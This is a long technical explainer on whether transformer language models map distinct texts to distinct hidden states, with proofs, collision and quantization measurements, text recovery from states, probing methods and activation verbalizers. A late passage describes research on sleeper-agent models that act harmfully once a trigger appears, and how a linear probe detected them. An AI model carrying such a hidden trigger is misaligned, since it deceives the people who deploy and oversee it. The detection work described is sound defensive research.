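The probability comes from the random starting values. The proof makes four assumptions.

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, at least one attention head in every layer and at least four numbers in each state.
- Every operation is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value.
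- The starting values come from a distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution.
- Training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

Real models easily meet the first assumption. The second holds for sums, products, exponentials and division by a quantity that is never zero, which cover most of what a transformer computes. It fails for ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions in 18 well-known models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all were analytic.

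### The proof

For the sentences "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes." and "Maharani serves seafood dishes.", let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states. The sentences collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. Since the network is analytic in its parameters θ, h is analytic too.

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. Suppose a model had a single parameter θ and gave the two sentences the states θ² and θ + 2. These are equal only if θ is 2 or −1, and a random draw from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly either number. The assumption that the function is analytic matters because a non-analytic function such as ReLU can be zero for every negative number without being zero everywhere, so a draw from a normal distribution centered at zero would land on a zero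 half the time.

It remains to show that h isn't zero everywhere. A single θ that separates the two texts is enough, even if it doesn't resemble a useful model. If the texts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set the layers to pass their input through unchanged. The last-token state is then the vector for the last token plus a vector for its position, and they can choose these vectors so that the two texts have different states.

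The two Maharani sentences both end in a full stop, so they need another construction. If each word is one token, the sentences have the same length and first differ at the third token. One can set an attention head to attend from the full stop almost entirely to the third token and copy one component of that token's vector. If "vegetarian" has that component and "seafood" lacks it, the last-token states differ.

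So each pair of texts collides only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. There are finitely many texts up to the maximum length, and therefore finitely many pairs, and a union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero. This proves the theorem for an untrained model.

Training could still move the parameters onto the collision set, even from a random start outside it. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. If the loss is θ² and η is 0.5, the step takes every starting point to zero, because θ − 0.5 · 2θ = 0. If θ = 0 caused a collision, a random start would not prevent it. With η = 0.25, the step halves θ, so different starting points stay different.

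The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volumes, and it is zero where the step flattens them. It is also analytic in θ, so the earlier argument applies. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with every parameter set to zero, where it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d. The exponent d is the number of entries in a state, and w is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the training example's target probabilities. The length of w is below 1, so the determinant is positive for any η below 1. A step can therefore flatten volumes only on a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the parameters still have probability zero of lying in the collision set.

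The result holds for any choice of training texts. Even if a developer picked every text to encourage the model to merge paraphrases, the probability of an exact collision would be zero.

Von Strauss extends the analysis to every layer. At a given layer, either every setting of the parameters produces a collision, or almost none does. Every setting produces collisions in the vectors before the first layer, because those vectors contain nothing about earlier tokens. The extension also covers other training methods, provided that their steps never map a set of parameter settings with positive volume to one with zero volume. Von Strauss argues that the widely used optimizer Adam meets this condition in exact arithmetic.

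### Models that the proof doesn't cover

The proof assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2. Llama and Mistral instead use rotary encodings, which adjust how strongly tokens attend to each other according to the distance between them. With these encodings alone, the theorem would be false. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens so far. If a text repeats one token, these vectors are identical, so their average is the same whatever the weights. A text of one token and a text that repeats it a hundred times would therefore have identical last-token states in every layer, for every θ.

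Llama avoids this because its tokenizer puts a special start token before the text, so the average always includes something different. A version of the theorem probably holds for such models, but its proof would need new settings that separate the texts.

The 18 models also include Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The functions inside the sub-networks are analytic, but the choice between them isn't, because a tiny change in θ can switch a token from one sub-network to another and make the output jump.

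A more general difficulty is that computers store parameters with limited precision, so they can represent only finitely many parameter settings. A finite set has measure zero, so the theorem does not rule out that every stored model lies in the collision set. Nothing suggests that this is so. Still, evidence about stored models has to come from measurement. Von Strauss describes the result as an idealization because of this limited precision, and also excludes training that clips large gradients or updates the parameters in low precision.

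The theorem also applies to token sequences, so it doesn't rule out collisions during tokenization. If a tokenizer lowercases its input, "Polish" and "polish" become the same token sequence.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

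| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

These are the models' separation margins on this sample. Some of the last-layer values disagree with others in the same paper.

| Model | Main collision test | Baseline for the quantization test | Example of a very close pair |
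|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.274 | 1.136 | 1.146 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.020 | 8.780 | none given |

The value 1.274 is listed for Mistral in one column and for Llama in the other two. This looks like a copying error, although swapping the two values in the first column would give Mistral 0.620, which doesn't match its other values either. The tests may have used different samples or numerical precision, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The prompts don't collide in either case, since even 0.620 is 620,000 times the threshold. But the margin for how much rounding Llama's states can tolerate is uncertain by a factor of two.

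Finding no collisions among 5 billion pairs is weaker evidence of injectivity than it may seem. Suppose a program assigned each text a random-looking 64-bit number. This map can't be injective on long texts, because it has only 2^64 possible values, but the chance of finding a collision among 5 billion pairs would be about one in 3.7 billion. A map can therefore pass the test and still have an enormous number of collisions elsewhere. The distances are more useful, because they show how much disturbance the states of these particular texts can tolerate.

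Another test took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared the resulting states. Nikolaou and colleagues report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. The number fits Gemma, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs of tokens for each prompt. It doesn't fit GPT-2, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives only about 13 billion pairs across all 10 prompts.

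The arithmetic also implies that they compared only continuations of the same prompt, so the texts in each pair differed in just the last token. Such pairs should be easy to separate, because the last token's vector feeds directly into the last-token state, while a difference earlier in the text can affect that state only through attention.

A smaller experiment tests that harder case. Nikolaou and colleagues prepended 10,000 different 50-token Wikipedia passages to the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The models predicted "dog" every time. The smallest distance between last-layer states was 6.227 for Llama and 3.494 for Mistral, so the states still depended on the earlier passage even though it didn't affect the top prediction.

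The closest pairs they inspected in the main sample were nearly identical pieces of Python code, differing by one or more blank lines at the end. This shows little about paraphrases, since 100,000 randomly chosen web pages and code files probably contain very few.

In all four models, the smallest distance increases with depth, and in Llama it grows more than 600-fold between the first layer and the last. Von Strauss found that much of this growth comes from the vectors getting longer. Each layer's margin divided by the average length of its vectors stayed roughly constant through the layers of the Llama and Qwen models tested, so deeper layers don't seem to separate texts much better relative to the length of their vectors.

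### States that are almost equal

Nikolaou and colleagues also grouped prompts by length. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the smallest distance rose with length at first and then levelled off, and they conclude that collisions are unlikely at any length. That conclusion is reasonable for texts like those they sampled, but it doesn't hold for the strings of repeated digits that Barbero and colleagues studied, where Gemma 7B's states became almost equal at about 50 digits.

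A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the start token and to every copy of a repeated digit. The start token's share of the average is 1/51 with 50 digits and 1/52 with 51 digits, a difference of less than 0.0004. In the 16-bit format that von Strauss used, consecutive numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can erase a change that small. The two states would still differ in exact arithmetic. Ordinary text contains few long runs of one token, which may explain why neither group's random samples revealed the problem.

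Von Strauss reports another sign that long texts are harder to separate. The measure is the distance between the states of two random texts with the same number of tokens, divided by the number of positions at which the texts differ. The smallest ratios tend to fall as texts grow from 16 to 512 tokens. This isn't good evidence that changing one token has less effect in a long text, because two random texts differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with length. Even if their states stayed 10 apart at every length, the ratio would fall from about 0.6 to about 0.02. Measuring the effect of changing one token would require comparing texts that differ in only one token.

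### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Quantization saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Von Strauss found collisions after quantizing to 4 bits, but Nikolaou and colleagues found none. The results are compatible because the two studies quantized different things.

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the model's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, before the model computed its states. Von Strauss ran the model normally, stored its states, and rounded those. The difference shows up even in a model that only multiplies each input by a single weight, 0.83. The table rounds to the nearest half.

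| Input | No rounding | Weight rounded to 1 | State rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.913 | 1.1 | 1 |

Rounding the weight produces a slightly different model that still gives the two inputs different states, whereas rounding the states merges them. Weight quantization can also merge the states, since a weight of 0.2 would round to zero and give both inputs the state 0. But in a model with billions of weights, weight quantization is much less likely to erase a difference.

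In the toy model, rounding the weight also increases the distance between the states, from 0.083 to 0.1. In the real models, 4-bit weights raised the smallest distance from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral. Neither distance doubled, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that quantization more than doubles it. Quantization may only have made the vectors longer, so a larger distance doesn't mean that it improved the representation.

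Von Strauss rounded every number in a layer to multiples of the same step, chosen so that 4 bits covered the largest number in any state at that layer. A few very large numbers can make the step too coarse for the rest. If the largest is 150, the step is 20, and every number between −10 and 10 becomes zero. The states (141, 3, −7) and (138, −2, 6) both become (140, 0, 0). With 8 bits the step would be about 1.2, small enough to keep these states apart. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,713 pairs of texts collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits.

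For states of 4,096 numbers, the earlier rule about rounding steps guarantees no collisions at 8 bits if the layer's largest number is less than about twice the separation margin. At 4 bits, the largest number has to be less than about an eighth of the margin. Von Strauss finds that Llama's layers are consistent with the 8-bit condition and that the deeper layers fail the 4-bit one. This check supports the explanation but doesn't prove that 8 bits are safe, because it uses the nearest-neighbor distance that 1% of texts fall below instead of the smallest distance. Von Strauss also notes that a separate scale for each coordinate could reduce the distortion, so the 1,713 collisions partly reflect a crude rounding method.

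### The counting argument

At 16 bits per number, Llama's last-token state has at most 2^65,536 possible values, as shown earlier, so some long texts must share the same state. We can also calculate the length at which this becomes certain. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, or about 2^16.97, so there are about 2^(16.97n) token sequences of length n.

| Length in tokens | Possible texts | Possible states |
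|---|---|---|
| 3,862 | about 2^65,533 | at most 2^65,536 |
| 3,863 | about 2^65,550 | at most 2^65,536 |

At 3,863 tokens, each possible state has to serve about 16,000 texts on average, and every further token multiplies this average by 128,256.

This is still very unlikely to make ordinary prompts collide. Suppose people and machines wrote 2 to the power 66 documents, which is more than 70 billion billion. If the states were spread at random over all the possible values, the chance of any collision among these documents would be about 1 in 2 to the power 65,405. Real states form clusters, and many of their numbers are related. But even if they varied only as much as 300 random bits, the chance would be about 1 in 2 to the power 169. Collisions are much more likely to come from pairs whose states are systematically close, like the strings of repeated digits.

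### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues designed SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a text from the hidden states of one layer. It requires a copy of the model and that layer's state at every position. In an invented example, the vocabulary contains only the tokens a, b and c, the text to recover is "a b", and each state is a single number.

| Position | Text recovered so far | Observed state | State with a | State with b | State with c |
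|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | a | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.5 |

The first state depends only on the first token. The algorithm runs the model on each of the three candidates and finds that *a* gives the observed value. It then keeps *a* in place and tries the three candidates for the second position, where *b* matches. Each position needs at most three trials, so a text of 20 tokens needs at most 60.

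If only the final state, 0.9, were available, one could not confirm the first token before guessing the second. One could still run all nine two-token texts and look for a match. For 20 tokens, one would have about 3.5 billion texts to try, even with this three-token vocabulary.

With a real vocabulary, SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when it tried candidates in random order. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it took about nine minutes to recover a 10-token prompt, but tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

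These successes provide little evidence about the last-token state. At every position, the algorithm only has to identify one new token, whose vector feeds directly into the state there. Before the first layer, one could recover the whole text by looking up each vector in a list.

The same distinction matters for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's text, so the same data-protection rules should apply. This is convincing for a server that keeps the states at every position, but less so for one that keeps only the last state, from which the text is recoverable in principle but not with SIPIT.

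### Recovering text from sentence embeddings

The theorem doesn't directly cover sentence embeddings. A similar proof may be possible for those that average the hidden states, since an average of analytic functions is also analytic. It would require finding parameters that separate each pair of texts after averaging, and showing that gradient steps on the contrastive loss don't collapse any region of parameter space to zero volume. If such a proof works, contrastive training would bring the embeddings of paraphrases close together but would almost never make them identical.

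An embedding has enough capacity to specify a short text exactly. One made of 1,024 16-bit numbers has 16,384 bits, while specifying 32 tokens from Llama's vocabulary takes about 543. Collisions become certain only at 966 tokens. But capacity is only an upper limit on what an embedding can keep, and training for meaning does little to reward using it for wording.

Nikolaou and colleagues report that in 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a separate program to rebuild text from an encoder's output through repeated corrections. Nikolaou and colleagues add that such programs usually produce approximate text and, unlike SIPIT, can't guarantee an exact match.

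A high recovery rate can overstate how much wording an embedding keeps, because a trained program can guess common phrases from the subject of a text, as the attempts to undo paraphrases showed for machine-written text. A better test would give the program the embeddings of a sentence and several paraphrases, and check whether it recovers the right wording from each. If it always produced the most common version, its success on ordinary text would come partly from guessing.

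### Injectivity without learning

The proof shows that, before any training, a network with random parameters gives different texts different states with probability one, even though its output is noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, training preserves this property. Injectivity is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about language.

Von Strauss's measurements fit this, since the separation margin of a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, measured relative to the length of its vectors, stayed close to its starting value of about 0.2 throughout training. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SIPIT on random sequences of 100 tokens. It recovered them as accurately as real sentences and more quickly, taking 107 seconds on average compared with 146 for text from GPT-2's training data.

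They suggest that because information survives from layer to layer, learning can't consist purely of compression. This is true if compression means discarding information completely. But a layer can also compress information by shrinking a difference until later layers barely respond to it, and training may well do this to differences in wording.

The theorem doesn't show that models ought to be injective either. Almost every setting of the parameters makes a model injective, including almost all of the useless ones, so injectivity can't explain why some settings are better than others. The argument for giving different wordings different representations has to come from tasks that depend on wording, such as quotation or recognizing an author.

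A developer can still get exact invariance by breaking one of the theorem's assumptions, for example by rewriting every text in a standard form before the model reads it or by permanently giving "sofa" and "couch" the same starting vector. But under the theorem, ordinary training of the kind it describes has zero probability of producing exact invariance on its own. A probe or causal test that finds no trace of the wording in a model trained this way therefore can't show that the information is gone.

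## What probes and verbal readouts show when no information is lost

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a text from the text's representation. If the language model is injective, the probe's success may be as uninformative as its failure, because the representation already determines the text.

### The information in an injective representation

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and a representation R, it is

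I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of T, the average number of bits it takes to specify T, and H(T | R) is the number of bits still needed by someone who knows R.

Suppose we pick one of the four restaurant sentences from the toy map at random and let T be its grammatical voice. Active and passive are equally likely, so H(T) is 1 bit. Whether e is 1, 0.01 or a billionth, the vector determines the voice, so H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information drops to 0 only when e is exactly 0.

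Pimentel and colleagues' argument depends on the fact that processing data can't add information about T. Let S be the text and let inv be the inverse of an injective map f. Then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; inv(f(S))) = I(T; S)

The first step holds because f(S) is computed from S, and the second because inv(f(S)) is computed from f(S). Since inv(f(S)) is S, the first and last quantities in the chain are equal, so all the quantities in between are too. The representation therefore carries exactly as much information about T as the text does. This is true for any property, whether or not the network has been trained.

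They made this argument about BERT, an older language model in which each token's vector depends on the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never gives two tokens in different sentences the same vector, arguing that there are far more possible vectors than sentences. That makes collisions seem unlikely but doesn't rule them out. For the last-token state of a decoder-only model, the injectivity theorem can now replace this assumption.

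A real probe gives only a lower bound on I(T; R), the mutual information between the property and the representation. If the probe's average loss on new examples is L bits, then I(T; R) is at least H(T) − L. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. But a perfect probe would measure how much the sentence reveals about the property, which depends on the language rather than on BERT.

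For each measurement, 50 probes were trained and the best was kept. For comparison, probes were also trained on fastText vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence.

| Property | Bits of uncertainty with no vector | With fastText | With BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| English grammatical relation | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Basque part of speech | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

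Most of what the probes found was available from the word alone. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Basque it did worse. Perfect probes could not produce that result if no information is lost, because BERT's vector would then determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. BERT's vectors contained the information, but the probe couldn't extract it as easily. So a probe's score depends on how easy a property is to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure.

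### A probe can fit random labels

Suppose a researcher records Llama-3.1-8B's last-token states for 1,000 sentences, flips a coin to label each state A or B, and trains a linear probe to predict the labels from the states. The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a state z by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs A if the total w · z is positive and B if it is negative.

The probe fits the labels perfectly if its weights w make w · z equal to 1 for every sentence labelled A and −1 for every sentence labelled B. These conditions form 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the states are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for each of the 2^1,000 ways to label the sentences.

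For example, a linear probe with weights (a, b, 0) maps the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3) to a and b. Since a and b can be any numbers, a probe of this form can fit any pair of labels.

Injectivity alone doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can fit any set of labels. With e = 1, the toy map sends its four sentences to four different vectors at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A linear probe can fit the coin-flip labels because the vectors have more dimensions than there are sentences, and it could do so even if the model had learned nothing.

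Perfect accuracy on the training sentences therefore shows nothing. On 1,000 new sentences, also labelled by coin flips, the probe would get about half right and would rarely score below 47% or above 53%. A score of 60% on new sentences would show that the property is related to the states in a way the probe can learn from 1,000 examples.

How much a probe's accuracy reveals about the model depends on the type of probe. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the values already in the state. A large neural network used as a probe could, with enough training data, learn to recover the sentence from the state and then compute the property itself. It would do well on new sentences even if the model had only kept their states distinct.

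### Measuring how easily a probe finds a property

New sentences can also share words with the training sentences, so a probe might succeed just by recognizing words. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. As Pimentel and colleagues describe them, the researcher gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. "Dishes" might always be a 3 and "serves" always a 7. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by remembering words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the resulting measure:

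selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 72% on the control task has a selectivity of 25 points.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is a large part of knowing a language. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. If 5% of the words are new and the guess is wrong for 80% of them, the table labels 96% of all words correctly. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that memorize poorly. The control task also gives each word only one label, although a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

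Another repair is to measure how many labelled examples the probe needs. Barez and colleagues report that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to measure description length, which depends on a probe's accuracy and complexity. One standard way to calculate this length is to imagine sending someone the labels in blocks. The number of bits needed to send each block is the total loss on that block, in bits, of a probe trained on the earlier blocks. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 labels, split equally between two values.

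| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost for a real property | Cost for coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–300 | first 100 | 80 bits | 200 bits |
| 301–1,000 | first 300 | 105 bits | 700 bits |
| Total | | 285 bits | 1,000 bits |

A probe no longer scores well just because it can fit random labels, since each block tests it on labels it hasn't seen. But the total depends on the type of probe and the size of the blocks. The total can also be low because the property is correlated with particular words, so one still has to compare it with the total for word vectors such as fastText's.

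Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, discuss a third measure, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It restricts the probes to a class V, such as linear probes, and counts only the information that this class can use:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that a probe in V can reach given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest that a probe in V can reach without R.

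The corners of the square show how this differs from mutual information. Let m and w be the numbers for meaning and wording, and let T be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Vector | Mutual information with T | Information a linear probe can use |
|---|---|---|
| (m, w) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (m, w, m × w) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra number helps because a linear probe can use the second vector to compute m + w − 2 × m × w, which is 1 when T holds and 0 when it doesn't. A layer that adds m × w has done part of the computation needed to find T, and the measure reflects this. Mutual information never increases from one layer to the next.

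The result depends on V, though, and nobody knows which class of probes best matches what a model's later layers can do. If V contains every function, the measure equals mutual information. If the probe's weights can be as large as needed, the measure ignores the size of a difference, so the toy map gets the same score for grammatical voice with e = 0.01 as with e = 1. The measure also uses the lowest possible loss, which is what a probe would reach with unlimited labelled data.

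Pimentel and Cotterell make the amount of data part of the measure. They treat the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples, d_N. The information that R gives this agent is

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

Each H is now the agent's average loss under the true distribution, so a mistaken belief increases it. Suppose R and T are two unrelated coin flips, but the agent believes that they match two times out of three. Before seeing R, its loss is 1 bit. After seeing R, it gives T's true value a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so its loss is 1.085 bits. The information is −0.085 bits, because the agent's mistaken belief made its predictions worse once it saw R.

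For probing, they choose a prior that makes the information zero before the agent has seen any examples. As the number of examples N grows, the information traces a curve that approaches the mutual information if the truth is among the agent's possible beliefs, and otherwise approaches the information usable by that class of probes. They found that with very little data, the agent overfitted and got less information from BERT's long vectors than from using no vector. This seems the most complete account of ease of extraction, but it describes how easily a particular learner extracts a property. A model's later layers have already been trained on enormous amounts of text, so what is hard for that learner might be easy for them.

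### Predicting the representation from the properties

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the probe, using an encoding probe that predicts the representation from a list of properties. They fit it with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. They measure its error as unexplained variance, the sum of squared errors divided by the total squared variation of the vectors. Then they remove one group of properties, refit the probe, and measure how much the error rises.

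In the toy map, an encoding probe can predict the vector perfectly from meaning and voice together, so the unexplained variance is 0. Without voice, it is 0.5 if e is 1, but only about 0.0001 if e is 0.01. An ordinary probe can recover voice perfectly in both cases. The encoding probe therefore measures something closer to near-invariance, since it shows how much of the variation between vectors comes from wording.

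Shen and colleagues mostly studied wav2vec2, a model that turns speech into vectors. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more to the encoding probe's predictions. In the top layers of a wav2vec2 model tuned to recognize speakers, an ordinary probe still identified speech sounds better than always guessing the most common one would. Removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs hardly changed its error in those layers, while removing the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance almost to 1.

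They also checked whether grammar is decodable from BERT only because it correlates with particular words. Removing the grammatical properties increased the error even when the probe kept the word vectors, so grammar contributed information beyond the words, though the words contributed more.

The method can miss nonlinear relationships, and Shen and colleagues warn that a group's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it. The size of a contribution also doesn't show whether the model uses a property. Later layers could amplify a difference that accounts for only 0.01% of the variance, as in the toy map.

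### Two readings of injectivity

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity is a sound foundation for probing, since if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Pimentel and colleagues' argument seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it implies that a successful probe is uninformative.

If a model is injective, its representation R contains as much information about a property T as the text S does, so I(T; R) = I(T; S). We know this before anyone trains a probe, and the probe's success or failure can't change it. The result shows whether this kind of probe could extract the property with this much data.

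Calling the theorem a "sound foundation" is therefore generous. It makes a probe unnecessary for finding out whether the information is present. It doesn't help researchers find out whether the model has put the information into a convenient form, because the theorem holds however hard the information is to extract.

Nikolaou and colleagues' claim also has limits. The representation can't contain more about the writer than the text does, so a probe for the writer's age may fail because the text doesn't reveal it. Rounding the states can erase some differences, as shown earlier.

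Sometimes all that matters is how easily information can be extracted. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger activates a harmful policy. The researchers took questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and averaged the difference between the model's states after the answers "yes" and "no". When they scored new inputs along the direction of this difference, a triggered input ranked above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

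The data used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, so the detector can't have learned the trigger from its labels. But the researchers suggest the two kinds of input differ so much that many directions would separate them. The result therefore supports using the detector, but doesn't show that the direction represents danger.

### Describing hidden states in words

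A verbalizer is a language model that receives the hidden states of another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. Barez and colleagues explain two influential methods.

Patchscopes needs no training. It runs a model on a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the state at the question mark with the one under study. The prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the next word should reveal what the inserted state contains.

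LatentQA trains the verbalizer on hidden states paired with questions and answers. For example, the target model receives an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris", and the verbalizer learns to answer a question about how the reply will sound. Activation oracles are a later version. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of additional trained weights.

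Verbalizers are language models, so they are very powerful probes and already know a lot about the world. If the hidden states contain the prompt, a verbalizer can recover it and answer from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this problem text inversion.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether earlier successes depended on privileged information, meaning something one can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. The paper uses six sets of questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses, and adds a baseline that receives the prompt and the question as text, with no hidden states. Scores are the average proportion of correct answers.

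| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model, so the text-only baseline is equivalent to asking the target directly. Neither method beat this baseline on average, so these questions can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge from one that reads only the prompt. The result doesn't show that the verbalizers ignored the hidden states, which were their only source for the prompt.

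In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the states in layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. When the reconstruction used the states at every position, the Llama model's average score was again 0.64. They write that this method always beats verbalizers restricted to the same layer, but in their results the LatentQA verbalizer did better on both sets of questions about athletes.

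When reconstruction used only a single position's state, the average score fell to about 0.3 at best. Patchscopes scored 0.38, but it made an attempt at every layer and was counted as correct if any attempt contained the answer. With one attempt from layer 15, it scored about 0.1.

### When the target knows something the verbalizer doesn't

Li and colleagues then invented people and trained the target on their biographies, so that it learned facts the verbalizer had never seen. In the first version, each person's name was a good clue to their country, favorite food and other attributes. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, the names and attributes were fantasy inventions. The table shows the results with Llama, averaged over six attributes.

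| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LatentQA verbalizer did well only when it could infer the answer from the name. After the attributes were shuffled, verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled data, mainly on sports and board games, where Li and colleagues think its many attempts produced correct answers by chance.

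The zeros in the last row are not conclusive, because a verbalizer that was never trained on an invented word may be unable to produce it, even if it detects that the state represents something unusual. The shuffled version avoids this problem by using real words as attributes, and its scores are still low.

They also ran the reverse experiment, in which only the verbalizer was trained on the fantasy biographies. A verbalizer that only translated the target's states should have been unable to answer questions about these people. The LatentQA version answered 27% correctly and the Patchscopes version 37%. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses from a short list of possible attributes. Even so, someone using the verbalizer would have wrongly concluded that the target had this knowledge.

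The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested factual questions. They show that verbalizers can report their own knowledge as if it were the target's, but they do not rule out that verbalizers sometimes read information from the target's representations.

### Replies and newer methods

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds to the evidence that question-answering tests reward text recovery. It trains a verbalizer only to reconstruct the source text, without showing it any questions. A version based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.411, compared with 0.433 for a similar verbalizer trained on questions and 0.516 for LatentQA. A smaller version improved from 0.348 to 0.409 after a round of training on preferences between outputs, while a question-trained verbalizer of the same size scored 0.374.

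Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions meant to be hard to answer from text alone. Claude took a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and split it in two. It then wrote a question about the second part, meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but which might be answerable from the model's hidden states for that part. Training on these questions was the largest of several improvements that together raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0.

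These questions make text inversion less useful but don't rule it out. Because the oracle is a modified copy of the target, it can estimate how the target would continue if it recovers the first part of the reasoning, and then use that estimate to answer a question about the second part. A question that Claude judges hard to answer from the text also may not be hard for the oracle.

In a more informative, direct comparison, Bauer and colleagues asked both the original oracle and Qwen3-8B why a Qwen3-8B model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the states of the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. With only the final state, the oracle scored 1.26. This is some evidence that the states contain information beyond the text, but the oracle had been trained to answer questions of this general kind and Qwen3-8B hadn't.

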